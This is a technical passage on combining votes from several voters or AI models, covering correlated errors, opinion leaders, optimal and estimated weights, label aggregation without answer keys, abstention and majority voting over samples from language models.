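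In this model, ρ is the correlation between the voters' scores. Their votes, counted as right or wrong, are less correlated. At a competence of 0.8, a score correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a vote correlation of 0.29, so the effective number of votes approaches 3.4 as the panel grows. Yet an unlimited panel is wrong 11.7% of the time, which is more often than three independent voters. The formula for the effective number does predict accuracy if we average the voters' scores instead of counting their votes. The average is wrong with probability Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)√n), where n is the effective number calculated from the score correlation. With ρ = 0.5, n can't exceed 2, and averaging two independent scores also gives an error rate of 11.7%. In small panels, averaging scores is slightly more accurate than voting. With three voters, it is wrong 15.1% of the time instead of 16.1%.

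Shared errors do even more damage to rules that require unanimity. Suppose three monitors must all approve an output before it goes out, and each approves a bad output 20% of the time. A bad output gets through 0.8% of the time if the monitors err independently, but 5.0% of the time if their scores have a correlation of 0.5.

### Opinion leaders

Some positive correlations leave no floor on the error. *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) introduced two models of dependent voters. In the one that later work took up, there is an opinion leader who is as competent as everyone else. Each of the other voters adopts the leader's verdict with some fixed probability and otherwise judges independently.

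Grofman and colleagues give an example in which voters have a competence of 0.6 and follow the leader 20% of the time. When the leader is wrong, only the 80% who vote independently can be right, and 60% of those are, which makes 48% of the panel. The majority of a large panel is therefore wrong whenever the leader is, so it is right only 60% of the time. If voters follow the leader 15% of the time, 85% × 60%, or 51%, of the panel is right even when the leader is wrong, and the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

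*To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) finds the threshold and extends the result to voters of unequal competence and to more than two options. A majority vote among many voters is reliable if they follow the leader with a probability below Δ/(1+Δ), where Δ is the probability that a voter left alone picks the right answer minus the probability that it picks the wrong one. With two options, the threshold is one sixth at a competence of 0.6 (Δ = 0.2) and three eighths at 0.8 (Δ = 0.6).

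The example also shows that the effective number of votes is a poor guide to how often a majority is right. In the leader model, the correlation between two votes is the square of the probability of following the leader. When voters follow 20% of the time, the correlation is 0.04 and the panel is worth up to 25 independent votes. Its majority is right 60% of the time, but the majority of 25 independent voters with a competence of 0.6 would be right 84.6% of the time. When voters follow 15% of the time, the correlation is 0.0225 and the panel is worth up to 44 votes. Its majority is certain to be right, but the majority of 44 independent voters with the same competence would not be.

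General theorems have to restrict the dependence between votes in some way, and the best-known example is Krishna Ladha's 1992 theorem. As Kaniovski summarises it, both parts of Condorcet's theorem still hold under positive correlation if the average correlation stays below a bound, which becomes tighter as the jury grows. A correlation low enough for the guarantee in a small jury can therefore be too high for it in a large one.

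Estlund (1994), in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argues that under certain conditions deferring to a leader can make each voter more competent without violating independence, which makes the group more accurate too. But *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) shows that the jury theorem can fail because the leader is reliable. To see how this could happen, suppose many models, each with an independent competence of 0.7, see a leader's verdict and then vote for the answer they think likelier. If the leader's competence is 0.9, its odds of 9 outweigh each model's own odds of 2.3, so every model repeats the leader and the panel is right 90% of the time. If the leader's competence is only 0.6, every model keeps to its own judgment. Each is then right only 70% of the time, but the majority is almost certain to be right.

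### What a copied vote is worth

Copying also changes the best weights. Suppose three independent voters each have a competence of 0.7, but one voter's answer is copied so that it counts three times, giving five votes in total. Under a plain majority the three copies always win, so the panel is right 70% of the time. Log-odds weights based on individual competence don't help, because they give all five votes the same weight. But if each copy counts as a third of a vote, the panel is equivalent to a majority vote of three independent voters and is right 78.4% of the time.

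The copies also cause overconfidence. If all five votes agree, someone who assumes they are independent will calculate a 98.6% probability that they are right, but the correct probability is 92.7%.

Three of the ten pairs in this panel have a correlation of 1 and the rest have 0, so the mean correlation is 0.3 and the formula gives 5/2.2, or 2.27 effective votes. The better weights give 3 effective votes. This is possible because the formula describes an equally weighted average, and unequal weights can do better.

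Shapley and Grofman propose the same fix for less extreme cases. They divide the voters into blocs whose members share errors with each other but not with members of other blocs, find the best rule within each bloc, and then treat each bloc as one voter with its own log-odds weight. They expect this to be close to optimal as long as any correlation between blocs is small.

For voters who copy only sometimes, Grofman and colleagues report a formula of Guillermo Owen's. If voters follow the leader with probability a, a vote that agrees with the leader should have weight

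log[(a + (1−a)p) / (a + (1−a)(1−p))]

With a competence of 0.6 and a 20% chance of following, a vote that agrees with the leader has a weight of 0.27 instead of the usual 0.41. If the others always follow, the weight is zero because the vote is a pure copy. A vote against the leader keeps its full weight of 0.41, since it cannot be a copy. In a large panel, about 68% of the voters agree with the leader when the leader is right, and 52% do when the leader is wrong. A plain majority sides with the leader in both cases, so it is right only 60% of the time. The weighted vote separates the two cases, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. Setting the weights requires knowing which voter is the leader and how often the others follow.

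### When weighting cannot help

In the copied panel, better weights worked because some voters were more entangled than others. Shapley and Grofman prove that without such differences, when swapping any two voters leaves all the probabilities unchanged, the best rule depends only on the vote count. Every pattern with the same number of votes for A is then equally strong evidence for A. A plain majority is the best rule if, for every number above half, it is at least as likely that this many voters are right as that this many are wrong.

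The Gaussian panel with equal competences and equal score correlations meets both conditions, so unequal weights can only make it worse. Shared errors are therefore not in themselves a reason to weight votes. What matters is whether they are shared unevenly. (For votes in general, equal competences and equal pairwise correlations do not quite guarantee the symmetry, because larger groups of voters could still differ in how often they fail together.)

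### How a useful voter can deserve a negative weight

With independent voters, only those who are right less than half the time get negative weights. Correlation can give one to a voter who is better than chance. The reason is easiest to see with numerical scores, such as a verifier might give. Suppose the truth Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the scores form a vector x equal to Yμ plus Gaussian noise. Here μ lists how strongly each score responds to the truth, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. The log of the ratio between the probability of x when Y is +1 and its probability when Y is −1 is

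½(x+μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x+μ) − ½(x−μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x−μ) = 2μᵀΣ⁻¹x

All the squared terms cancel. What remains is a weighted sum of the scores, with weights proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. For two scores whose noise has variance 1 and correlation ρ, inverting the matrix gives weights proportional to

μ₁ − ρμ₂ and μ₂ − ρμ₁

The second weight is negative whenever μ₂ is smaller than ρμ₁. For example, let μ₁ be 1, μ₂ be 0.3 and ρ be 0.6. On its own, the first score points to the right answer 84.1% of the time and the second 61.8%. The weights are 0.82 and −0.30:

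| How the two scores are combined | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 76.6% |
| Weights that ignore the correlation (1 and 0.3) | 81.7% |
| First score alone | 84.1% |
| Best weights (0.82 and −0.30) | 85.7% |

The second score contains little signal but much of the first score's noise, so subtracting some of it from the first score removes more noise than signal. Adding it with a small positive weight, as one normally would with weak evidence, is worse than ignoring it.

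If all the scores are equally good and equally correlated, Σ⁻¹μ gives them equal weights, in line with the symmetry result.

The same thing can happen with plain votes. Suppose voter A is right 70% of the time. Voter B makes every mistake that A makes and is also wrong on another 15% of questions, so it is right 55% of the time. Voter C is independent of both and right 68% of the time. When A and B disagree, A must be right, because B is never right when A is wrong. When they agree, they are right with probability 0.55/0.85, or 64.7%, so C is more likely to be right than they are. The best rule is to follow A when B disagrees with it and C when B agrees with it. This is a weighted vote in which B's weight is negative, and it is right 72.8% of the time. A plain majority and a log-odds vote based on the three individual competences are each right 65.2% of the time, which is worse than the 70%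 from following A alone.

Turkmen and colleagues prove a general version, again assuming that errors don't depend on which answer is right. The information a new voter adds to a panel equals the information in its verdict alone, minus the overlap between its verdict and the panel's verdicts, plus the overlap between its errors and the panel's errors. The overlap in errors adds information because someone who knows how errors go together can infer from the votes who has erred. Choosing voters only for being accurate and unlike the others ignores this last term.

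However, a negative weight depends on the correlation being right. If the two scores above had a correlation of 0.2 instead of the assumed 0.6, weighting them by 0.82 and −0.30 would give the right answer 81.5% of the time, less often than using the first score alone.

### When dependence makes a panel better

Positive correlation usually hurts a majority, while negative correlation usually helps because one voter's mistake makes the others more likely to be right. Shapley and Grofman construct an extreme case in which one of three voters is certain to be wrong, perhaps because an adversary has enough resources to deceive exactly one. Nobody knows which voter it is. The other two are each right 90% of the time, independently, so any given voter is right 60% of the time. A majority of three independent voters with that accuracy would be right 64.8% of the time, but here the majority is right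 whenever both undeceived voters are, which is 81% of the time. The correlation is −0.375, and the formula gives 12 effective votes for the three voters.

A better rule still is to follow the majority when the vote is 2–1 and choose the other answer when it is unanimous. At least one voter is wrong on every question, so when all three agree, all three are wrong. This rule is right 82% of the time, and no weighted vote can reproduce it, even with negative weights. For a weighted vote to follow every 2–1 majority, any two weights must add up to more than the third. All three then add up to more than zero, so a unanimous answer wins.

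The other example has nine equally competent voters in three groups of this kind, with the groups independent of one another. A majority vote of all nine is right 88.6% of the time. Taking a majority within each group and then a majority of the three results is right 90.5% of the time. This two-stage rule is not a weighted vote of the nine individuals either. So when voters are dependent, a search for the best weights may miss better rules that are not weighted votes.

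These examples seem to contradict the main theorem of Nitzan and Paroush (1984), *The significance of independent decisions in uncertain dichotomous choice situations*, that independent voting is at least as good as any pattern of interdependence. The theorem cannot cover every possible pattern of errors, because Shapley and Grofman's three voters would be a counterexample. It should hold when dependence comes from voters imitating one another, because imitation replaces a voter's own judgment with one the panel already has, which can only discard information.

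The average correlation between voters in a large panel can't be strongly negative. Two voters can always be wrong on opposite occasions, but Kaniovski notes that three cannot all be opposed to one another. Since the variance of the number of correct votes can't be negative, the average correlation among k equally competent voters is at least −1/(k−1), which is −0.5 for three voters and −0.1 for eleven.

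Suspicion of unanimity has a wider application, because it does not require negative correlation. The *State-dependent error correlations* paper proves that when voters share errors more strongly on bad proposals than on good ones, overwhelming approval can be weaker evidence of quality than a more divided vote. Suppose, for instance, that five monitors each approve a good output 80% of the time, independently. One bad output in ten contains a trick that fools all five, and each monitor independently approves any other bad output 20% of the time. If half of all outputs are bad, these are the chances that an output is good:

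| Approvals among five monitors | Chance that the output is good |
|---|---|
| 3 | 81.6% |
| 4 | 98.6% |
| 5 | 76.6% |

A single rejection is reassuring here because it rules out the trick. If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, the best rule still passes outputs with unanimous approval. But if passing a bad output is about 3.3 to 4.4 times as harmful as blocking a good one, the best rule passes outputs with three or four approvals and holds back those with five. If passing a bad output is somewhat more harmful than that, the best rule passes only outputs with exactly four approvals.

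## What is proved about weights that must be estimated

Suppose five independent voters each have a competence of 0.7, but someone rates one of them at 0.99. That voter's log-odds weight is 4.60, and the other four have 3.39 between them. The overrated voter now decides every question alone, and the panel's accuracy falls from 83.7% to 70%. Smaller errors do less damage:

| Rating of one voter whose competence is 0.7 | What the weighted vote amounts to | Accuracy |
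|---|---|---|
| 0.16 to 0.49 | The other four decide, and a tie goes against this voter | 73.1% |
| 0.51 to 0.84 | A plain majority | 83.7% |
| 0.85 to 0.96 | This voter wins if at least one other agrees | 76.6% |
| 0.97 or more | This voter decides alone | 70.0% |

A wide range of wrong ratings costs nothing.

### Which errors change the winner

Multiplying every log-odds weight by the same positive constant never changes the winner, because it multiplies both sides' totals equally. Doubling the weights, for example, is the same as squaring every voter's odds. A voter whose competence is 0.7 would then be rated at 0.84, and one whose competence is 0.9 at 0.99, but the same side would win every vote even with ratings that are far too high.

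Multiplying all the weights by the same factor does change the reported confidence. After a 4–1 vote among five voters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority has a 92.7% chance of being right, but doubled weights would give 99.4%. Thresholds also become wrong, because the prior odds and the costs of errors don't scale with the weights. For the five cautious monitors from earlier, halving all the weights lowers the calculated chance that an output is bad after two alarms from 70.6% to 13.5%. The rule then requires a third alarm and catches 68.3% of bad outputs instead of 91.3%.

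Squaring the odds is also harmful when there are more than two options. With K options, a voter's weight is log(K−1) plus the log-odds, and squaring doubles only the log-odds. For example, with four options, three voters with accuracy 0.4 who agree should narrowly outweigh one voter with accuracy 0.7. After squaring, the single voter has more than three times their combined weight.

*The robustness of the optimal weighted majority rule to probability distortion* (2009) considers a distortion proposed by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. It proves that with two symmetric options, this distortion changes neither the best rule nor its weights. This is plausible because in Tversky and Kahneman's formula, the ratio of the distorted p to the distorted 1−p is p/(1−p) raised to a fixed power, so every log-odds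 weight shrinks by the same factor. The result doesn't cover an evaluator who misjudges one voter more than the others.

Differences in a model's error rate between questions can also change which answer wins. Suppose model A is right 95% of the time on programming questions and 55% on legal ones, while two other models are right 70% of the time on both. If half the questions are of each kind, A averages 75%, and weights based on the averages give the same result as a plain majority vote, which is right 80.5% of the time. With separate weights for each subject, A's answer would decide every programming question, and overall accuracy would rise by about three percentage points.

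The majority's share of the votes is usually lower than its chance of being right, though people often use the share as the confidence. The 4–1 majority above has 80% of the votes and a 92.7% chance of being right. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) proves that as a panel of independent voters grows, its vote shares become calibrated only if the voters' weighted average accuracy approaches 100%. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority's share settles near 70% while the majority becomes almost certain to be right.

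One remedy is temperature scaling, which raises all the probabilities to a common power and rescales them to sum to one, without changing which answer wins. On 39 datasets labelled by people, Singer and colleagues found that it reduced the average gap between a majority vote's stated confidence and its accuracy only from 12.0 to 10.6 percentage points.

### Weights from a test with known answers

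The usual way to estimate a voter's competence is to give it m test questions and count the number it gets right, k. Berend and Kontorovich use the name "plug-in rule" for putting the observed share k/m straight into the log-odds formula. They prove that plug-in weights do nearly as well as the true weights if the test is long enough, although no rule based on test results is best for every possible set of competences.

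For five voters with accuracy 0.7, the guarantee requires about 28,600 test questions per voter to put every weight within 0.1 of its true value with 95% probability. A normal approximation suggests that about 3,100 would be enough. Most panels don't need weights this precise, as the first table shows.

A worse problem with short tests is that a voter may get every question right. Its estimated competence is then 1 and its weight is infinite, so it overrules every voter without a perfect record. If two voters with perfect records disagree, the rule gives no answer. Among five voters with a true competence of 0.7, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is 60% after five questions and 13% after ten.

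Berend and Kontorovich analyse two alternatives. The cautious weight is k/m − ½, which is proportional to the log-odds weight near one half but can never exceed ½. The Bayesian weight is log((α+k)/(β+m−k)), where α and β act like right and wrong answers that the voter gave before the test. Setting both to 1 means that every competence was equally likely beforehand. After ten test questions, the weights are:

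| Right answers out of ten | Plug-in | Cautious | Bayesian, α = β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Infinite | 0.50 | 2.40 |
| 9 | 2.20 | 0.40 | 1.61 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose one voter gets all ten right and the other four get seven each, although all five have a competence of 0.7. The plug-in rule lets the lucky voter decide alone, which gives an accuracy of 70%. Under the other two rules, the lucky voter wins only if at least one other voter agrees, which gives 76.6%. Stronger prior knowledge helps more. If earlier models of this kind were right about 70% of the time, an evaluator might set α to 14 and β to 6. The weights then become log(24/6) = 1.39 for the lucky voter and log(21/9) = 0.85 for each of the others. With these weights, the result always matches the plain majority, which has an accuracy of 83.7%.

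The Bayesian rule is the best possible if the competences follow the assumed prior. Berend and Kontorovich could not calculate its error rate and left that as an open problem.

Cautious weights lose little accuracy even when the competences are known exactly. A perfect voter has a cautious weight of 0.5, so two voters with competences slightly above 0.75 can outvote it, and both are wrong in about one case in 16. Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that the loss compared with log-odds weights is never larger than this 1/16, or 6.25 percentage points. They also prove that cautious weights can work with only one test question per voter if there are enough voters. For voters with competence 0.7, their bound then guarantees an error below 1% with 360 voters, compared with 55 when the competences are known.

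Simulations with panels of five compared the three rules. With competences chosen to make the cautious rule look as bad as possible, the Bayesian rule was best on very short tests, and the plug-in rule overtook both others at about 13 questions. With competences drawn at random between 0 and 1, the Bayesian rule was always best, as expected from the theory, and the plug-in rule needed about 60 questions to overtake the cautious rule.

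*Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (2026) also proposes bounded weights based on short assessments. It proves that any bounded weights that rise with competence increase the average margin in favour of the right answer, compared with equal weights. But a larger average margin doesn't always mean higher accuracy. For example, suppose four voters are each right with probability 0.7 and a fifth with probability 0.71. Giving the fifth voter 46 times the weight of each of the others raises the average margin but lowers accuracy from 84% to 71%, because that voter then decides every vote.

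### Learning weights without an answer key

Often there are no known answers to test voters on. The votes alone can still reveal competence, because accurate independent voters agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones. Suppose that over a very large number of two-option questions, voters A and B agree 66% of the time, A and C 58%, and B and C 54%. If two independent voters have competences p and q on both options, then twice their agreement rate minus one is (2p−1)(2q−1). The three products are therefore 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is (2p−1)² for A, so A's competence is 0.9. B's is then 0.7 and C's is 0.6. (Competences of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 would produce the same agreement rates, so one has to assume that the voters are mostly right.)

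Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the standard method, for patient records whose true entries are unknown. It works as follows:

1. Guess the answer to every question. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) describes a majority vote as the usual starting point.
2. Mark each voter against these guesses. This gives a table of how often the voter chooses each option when a given option is right, so a monitor gets separate hit and false-alarm rates.
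3. Use the tables and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability of each answer to each question.
4. Mark the voters again. If a question's answer is A with probability 0.8, it counts as 0.8 of a question with answer A and 0.2 of one with answer B. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates stop changing.

The first marking scores the three voters above at 85%, 81% and 73%. The weaker voters score too well because each one's vote helps to form the majority it is marked against. Later rounds correct this, and by the sixth marking A outweighs the other two combined, so the panel's accuracy rises from the majority's 83.4% to A's 90%.

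The procedure that Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure" can settle on estimates that are better than any similar ones but not the best overall. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, instead start it from an estimate based on agreement patterns. They prove that the estimates then improve with more data at nearly the fastest possible rate, provided that the voters err independently.

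### How a block of voters can rate itself accurate

If voters share errors, their agreement no longer indicates accuracy. Suppose two voters are copies of one model with a competence of 0.6, and three others have a competence of 0.7 each and are independent of the copies and of each other. The copies always agree, so they are usually in the majority, and they score 84.7% in the first marking while the others score 69.3%. The two copies now outweigh the other three combined. Each further round moves the copies closer to 100% and the independent voters closer to 54%, which is how often they agree with the copies.

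| Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal | 72.1% |
| Log-odds weights from an answer key | 78.4% |
| Dawid and Skene's method | 60.0% |

The learned weights do worse than equal weights here, although the method would have worked well on independent voters.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare imperfect diagnostic tests. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated four tests that tended to miss the same patients and a fifth that was independent of them. The fifth test correctly cleared 99% of healthy people. A model that assumed all five tests were independent underestimated this figure, and its 95% intervals contained the true value in only 8.3% of simulations. When the model allowed for the shared errors, the intervals contained it in 96.9%. Still, wrongly assuming independence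 was much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth, as an evaluator does when marking a panel against a single AI judge.

Such blocks can be detected without an answer key. If voters are independent, the covariance between any two voters' votes is the product of two numbers, one for each voter, so for any four voters, cov(1,2) × cov(3,4) should equal cov(1,4) × cov(3,2). With votes coded as +1 and −1, the two copies and two of the independent voters above give 0.16 on one side and 0.0064 on the other. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) looks for pairs that often violate this equation and uses them to group the voters. It then estimates one hidden verdict for each group and applies Dawid and Skene's model to the groups.

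Jaffe and colleagues tested this on programs that detect cancer mutations in DNA. In one dataset, a plain vote had a balanced error (the average of the two error rates) of 4.3%. Weights learned under the independence assumption reduced it to 2.3%, and grouping reduced it to 1.8%. Weights based on the programs' true accuracies also gave 2.3%, so the remaining loss came from assuming independence rather than from errors in estimating accuracy. In another dataset, the best single program beat every combination.

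Such checks can't detect a hidden source that all voters depend on if the voters otherwise err independently. Their votes then look exactly like those of an independent panel, with the source's verdict in place of the truth, so detecting the source requires some questions with known answers.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that a rule that ignores dependence between judges can keep making errors even with unlimited judges and exact individual error rates. In the paper's example, judges vote almost independently on one kind of item, while on the other kind a large majority votes the same way, whether yes or no. Each judge votes yes half the time on both kinds, so individual error rates don't help tell them apart, but in a large panel the size of the majority identifies the kind of item almost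 perfectly. The paper extends the result to judges who are all slightly better than chance. A rule that assumes independence then treats a large majority for the wrong answer as strong evidence, and its error rate never falls to zero. The best rule in the paper's model is still a weighted vote if judges depend on each other in the same way on both kinds of item. Otherwise it also needs terms for pairs of votes. In a related approach, *CARE* (2026) models hidden factors that influence all the judges, such as the length of an answer.

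### Updating weights as results come in

If the correct answer becomes known after each vote, the weights can improve during use. The classic method is Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm from 1989, which gives every voter a starting weight of 1 and multiplies a voter's weight by a constant, such as one half, whenever it is wrong. With a constant of one half, the total weight falls by at least a quarter each time the panel errs, because at least half of the weight was on the wrong side. The total can't fall below the weight of the best voter, which is (½)^m after m mistakes, so a panel of n voters makes at most 2.41 × (m + log₂ n) mistakes.

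This proof does not assume independent errors, and it holds even if an adversary chooses the errors. But the guarantee is weak. If the best of five voters makes 30 mistakes in 100 questions, the panel could still make up to 77. The guarantee also compares the panel only with its best member, which a good panel should outperform.

*Online Mixture of Experts* (Liu and Etesami, 2025) compares its algorithm with the best weighted vote. The algorithm keeps a range of plausible competences for each voter, finds the best weights for the top of each range, takes the vote, and updates the ranges after seeing who was right. Using the top of each range gives voters with few past answers a chance to influence the vote. Over T questions with N voters, the total accuracy lost relative to the best weighted vote grows no faster than √(NT log T), so the bound on the loss per question falls to about an eighth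 as T rises from 1,000 to 100,000. A second algorithm removes weak voters and gives the rest equal votes. In a test with nine language models on school maths problems, the weighted version reached its target accuracy of 92.7%.

The algorithm's weights assume independent voters, so if models share errors, the weights can still be wrong however much feedback there is.

Without feedback, Dawid and Skene's method can also run one question at a time. *Online Crowdsourcing* (2015) proves that such a version converges to estimates that no small change would improve, though very different estimates may be better.

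### Voters that abstain or state their own confidence

A voter that is probably unreliable can also abstain. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) proves a jury theorem for this case. Each voter has a fixed but unknown competence, answers practice questions, and learns which answers were right. It then calculates the probability that its competence is above one half, and votes on the final question only if this probability exceeds a threshold. With a uniform prior, for example, three right answers and two wrong ones give a probability of 66%, so the voter would vote if the threshold were 50% and abstain if it were 75%.

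In one of Karge's simulations, half the voters have a competence of 75% and half have 35%. With 19 practice questions and a threshold of 50%, about 99% of the strong voters vote but only 9% of the weak ones, which raises the average competence of those voting from 55% to 72%. For 50 voters, the majority's accuracy is about 99% by a normal approximation, compared with 73% if everyone votes. Karge also proves a lower bound on accuracy, but it guarantees only 17% here, and it weakens as practice gets longer even though practice improves the selection.

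According to the theorem, accuracy also approaches 100% as the panel grows if average competence stays above one half by a fixed margin and every competent voter has at least some fixed chance of voting. These conditions are enough when all voters have the same prior and threshold, because stronger voters are then more likely to vote, but not when weak voters are more confident than strong ones. Suppose 200 voters have competence 0.75 but only half of them vote because they are modest, while 200 voters with competence 0.35 always vote. Both conditions hold, but on average 145 votes are right and 155 are wrong, so a much larger panel with the same mix is almost always wrong.

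Practice with feedback protects against some of this. In Karge's simulations, panels still did better if voters could abstain, even when strong voters started out pessimistic and weak ones optimistic. Very strict thresholds reduced accuracy because too many good voters abstained.

Karge's voters abstain because of their overall record, but a model can also state its confidence on each question. If it reports a calibrated probability c, Bayes' rule gives its vote on that question a weight of log(c/(1−c)). A simpler version counts only confident votes. Suppose three independent voters are each right 70% of the time overall and confident on a random half of the questions. If only confident voters take part, and a coin toss settles ties and cases where everyone abstains, the result depends on what their confidence is worth:

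| Confident verdicts right | Hesitant verdicts right | Everyone votes | Only confident voters vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 78.4% | 85.9% |
| 70% | 70% | 78.4% | 68.6% |
| 50% | 90% | 78.4% | 50.0% |

When a voter's confidence carries no information about whether the voter is right, abstention only discards votes, and the panel does worse than a single voter. Abstention discards the best votes when voters are confidently wrong.

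Karge's theorem assumes independent errors, and correlated errors are left to future work. Shared misconceptions are especially harmful when votes are weighted by stated confidence. If one model gives a wrong answer with 99% confidence, six independent voters who are each 70% confident in the right answer are needed to outvote it. If a second model makes the same mistake with the same confidence, eleven are needed.

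## Experiments with many samples from one model

When only the votes are known, repeated samples from one model should get equal weight. Unequal weights can help only if other information, such as the model's confidence in each sample, helps distinguish right samples from wrong ones. In experiments, weighting by confidence has usually raised accuracy by about one percentage point or less over a plain vote. Discarding the less confident samples has raised accuracy much more in some tests and lowered it in others.

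### The first comparison of weighted and equal votes

Wang and colleagues tested self-consistency in 2022 on the language models of the time. They drew 40 samples per question and compared the most common answer with a single answer from greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). On GSM8K, the school maths problems of Cobbe and colleagues, the vote helped every model:

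| Model | One greedy answer | Most common of 40 answers |
|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20 billion parameters | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% |

The weakest model gained least, probably because its right answers were rarely common enough to win the vote. Gains were also small on some other tasks, such as one set of common-sense questions where the vote raised PaLM's accuracy only from 79.0% to 80.7%.

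Wang and colleagues then weighted each sample by the probability that the model gave to its own solution. These are PaLM's results on GSM8K:

| How the answer is chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal votes | 74.4% |
| Votes weighted by average probability per token | 74.1% |
| Votes weighted by the probability of the whole solution | 59.9% |
| Highest average probability per token, ignoring the number of votes | 22.1% |

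The probability of a whole solution is a product with one factor per token, so it mostly measures length. If each factor is about 0.9, a solution that is 50 tokens shorter gets about 194 times the weight. Averaging over tokens removes this bias, but the weights are then so similar that the vote is nearly unweighted. The last row shows how much of the useful information is in the counts.

Wang and colleagues concluded that the model could not distinguish well between right and wrong solutions. Later experiments suggest this was too pessimistic, because small differences in confidence carry some information if the weights magnify them.

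### Where the vote ends up as samples accumulate

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 35% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. The other 25% of its samples are wrong in ways that never repeat. More samples soon make it almost certain that the right answer has appeared, but they do not make it win:

| Samples | Right answer has appeared | Right answer wins the vote |
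|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 10 | 98.7% | 43% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 28% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 3% |

With ten samples, the vote is more accurate than a single sample because the scattered answers can no longer win. With more samples, accuracy falls, because the wrong answer's expected lead is 5% of the number of samples, while random fluctuations in the lead grow only with the square root of that number. By the law of large numbers, the right answer's share settles at 35% and the wrong answer's at 40%, so a plurality vote converges to the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct.

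A weighted vote converges to the answer with the largest product of frequency and mean weight, because an answer with frequency f and mean weight w has a total weight of about n × f × w after n samples. In the example, the right answer has a frequency of 0.35 and the wrong answer 0.40, so the right answer wins only if its samples have more than 0.40/0.35 ≈ 1.14 times the mean weight of the wrong ones. If the ratio is lower, extra samples still make the wrong answer more likely to win.

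This rule explains why PaLM's weights made so little difference. If right samples have an average weight of 0.90 and wrong ones 0.88, the ratio is only 1.02, so weighting changes the result only when the two answers are almost equally common. A score that only reflects how hard a question is can't help choose among its answers, because it scales all their weights equally.

Discarding samples follows the same rule, with weights of 0 and 1, so an answer's mean weight is the share of its samples that the filter keeps. If a filter keeps 12% of the right samples and 8% of the wrong ones, the ratio of mean weights is 1.5 and the right answer wins. A filter that keeps a larger share of the wrong samples can just as easily overturn a correct vote.

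### How often the most common answer is right

Bay and Yearick used logs of samples that other researchers had published to measure the ceiling on voting. One set has up to 10,000 samples per problem from two Llama 3 models, on GSM8K and on MATH, a collection of harder competition problems. The other set comes from a much smaller Llama model on MATH-500, a subset of 500 MATH problems. The model answered each problem 256 times in each of five sessions.

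| Model and problems | One sample is right | Right answer is among the samples | Most common answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters, GSM8K | 77% | 100% | 87% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion, GSM8K | 93% | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion, MATH-500 | 27% | 88% | 45% |

The smallest model found the right answer at least once for 88% of the problems, but voting selected it for only 45%. Increasing the number of samples from 64 to 256 barely improved the vote. Requiring a strict majority would have solved only about 20% of the problems, because the model was right more than half the time on only that many. More than half of the vote's successes therefore came from problems the model usually got wrong, where its errors were so scattered that no single wrong answer beat the right one.

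The ceiling also matters for stronger models. Li and Long (2026) found in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* that wrong answers outvoted right ones on more than a quarter of MATH-500 problems, both for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and for an open model with 7 billion parameters. Agreement among samples can show that a vote has settled, but measuring how often the settled answer is right requires questions with known answers.

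### Independent samples with correlated results

Bay and Yearick report two correlations that seem to contradict each other. The correlation between two samples of the same problem was between 0.41 and 0.61 when they pooled many problems, but 0.0007 within a fixed problem. They got the second figure by comparing the small model's success rate on each problem across its five sessions, which varied hardly more than chance would predict.

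Both can be true, as with the earlier model that is right 95% of the time on two thirds of questions and 20% of the time on the rest. If the first sample on a randomly chosen question is right, the question is probably easy, so the chance that the second sample is right rises from 70% to 88%. The variance of the success rate across questions is (2/3) × 0.25² + (1/3) × 0.5² = 0.125. Dividing this by 0.7 × 0.3 gives a correlation between samples of 0.60, which comes entirely from differences in difficulty.

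With the pooled correlation, the formula for the effective number of votes gives about two independent observations for 10,000 samples of one problem. That is correct for someone estimating the model's average accuracy, who learns little from a third sample of the same problem and would learn more from a new problem. In a vote on one question, however, samples beyond the second are still useful. Ten thousand samples will identify the model's most common answer unless the top answers are almost equally common, though whether that answer is right depends on the question.

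### How many samples a vote needs

Bay and Yearick recommend roughly as many samples for choosing an answer as the model has effective answers. They define the number of effective answers as 1 divided by the sum of the squared answer frequencies, so ten equally common answers count as 10, and one dominant answer with a few rare ones counts as little more than 1. The small model's median number of effective answers on MATH-500 was about 13. They conclude that a few dozen samples capture almost all of the benefit.

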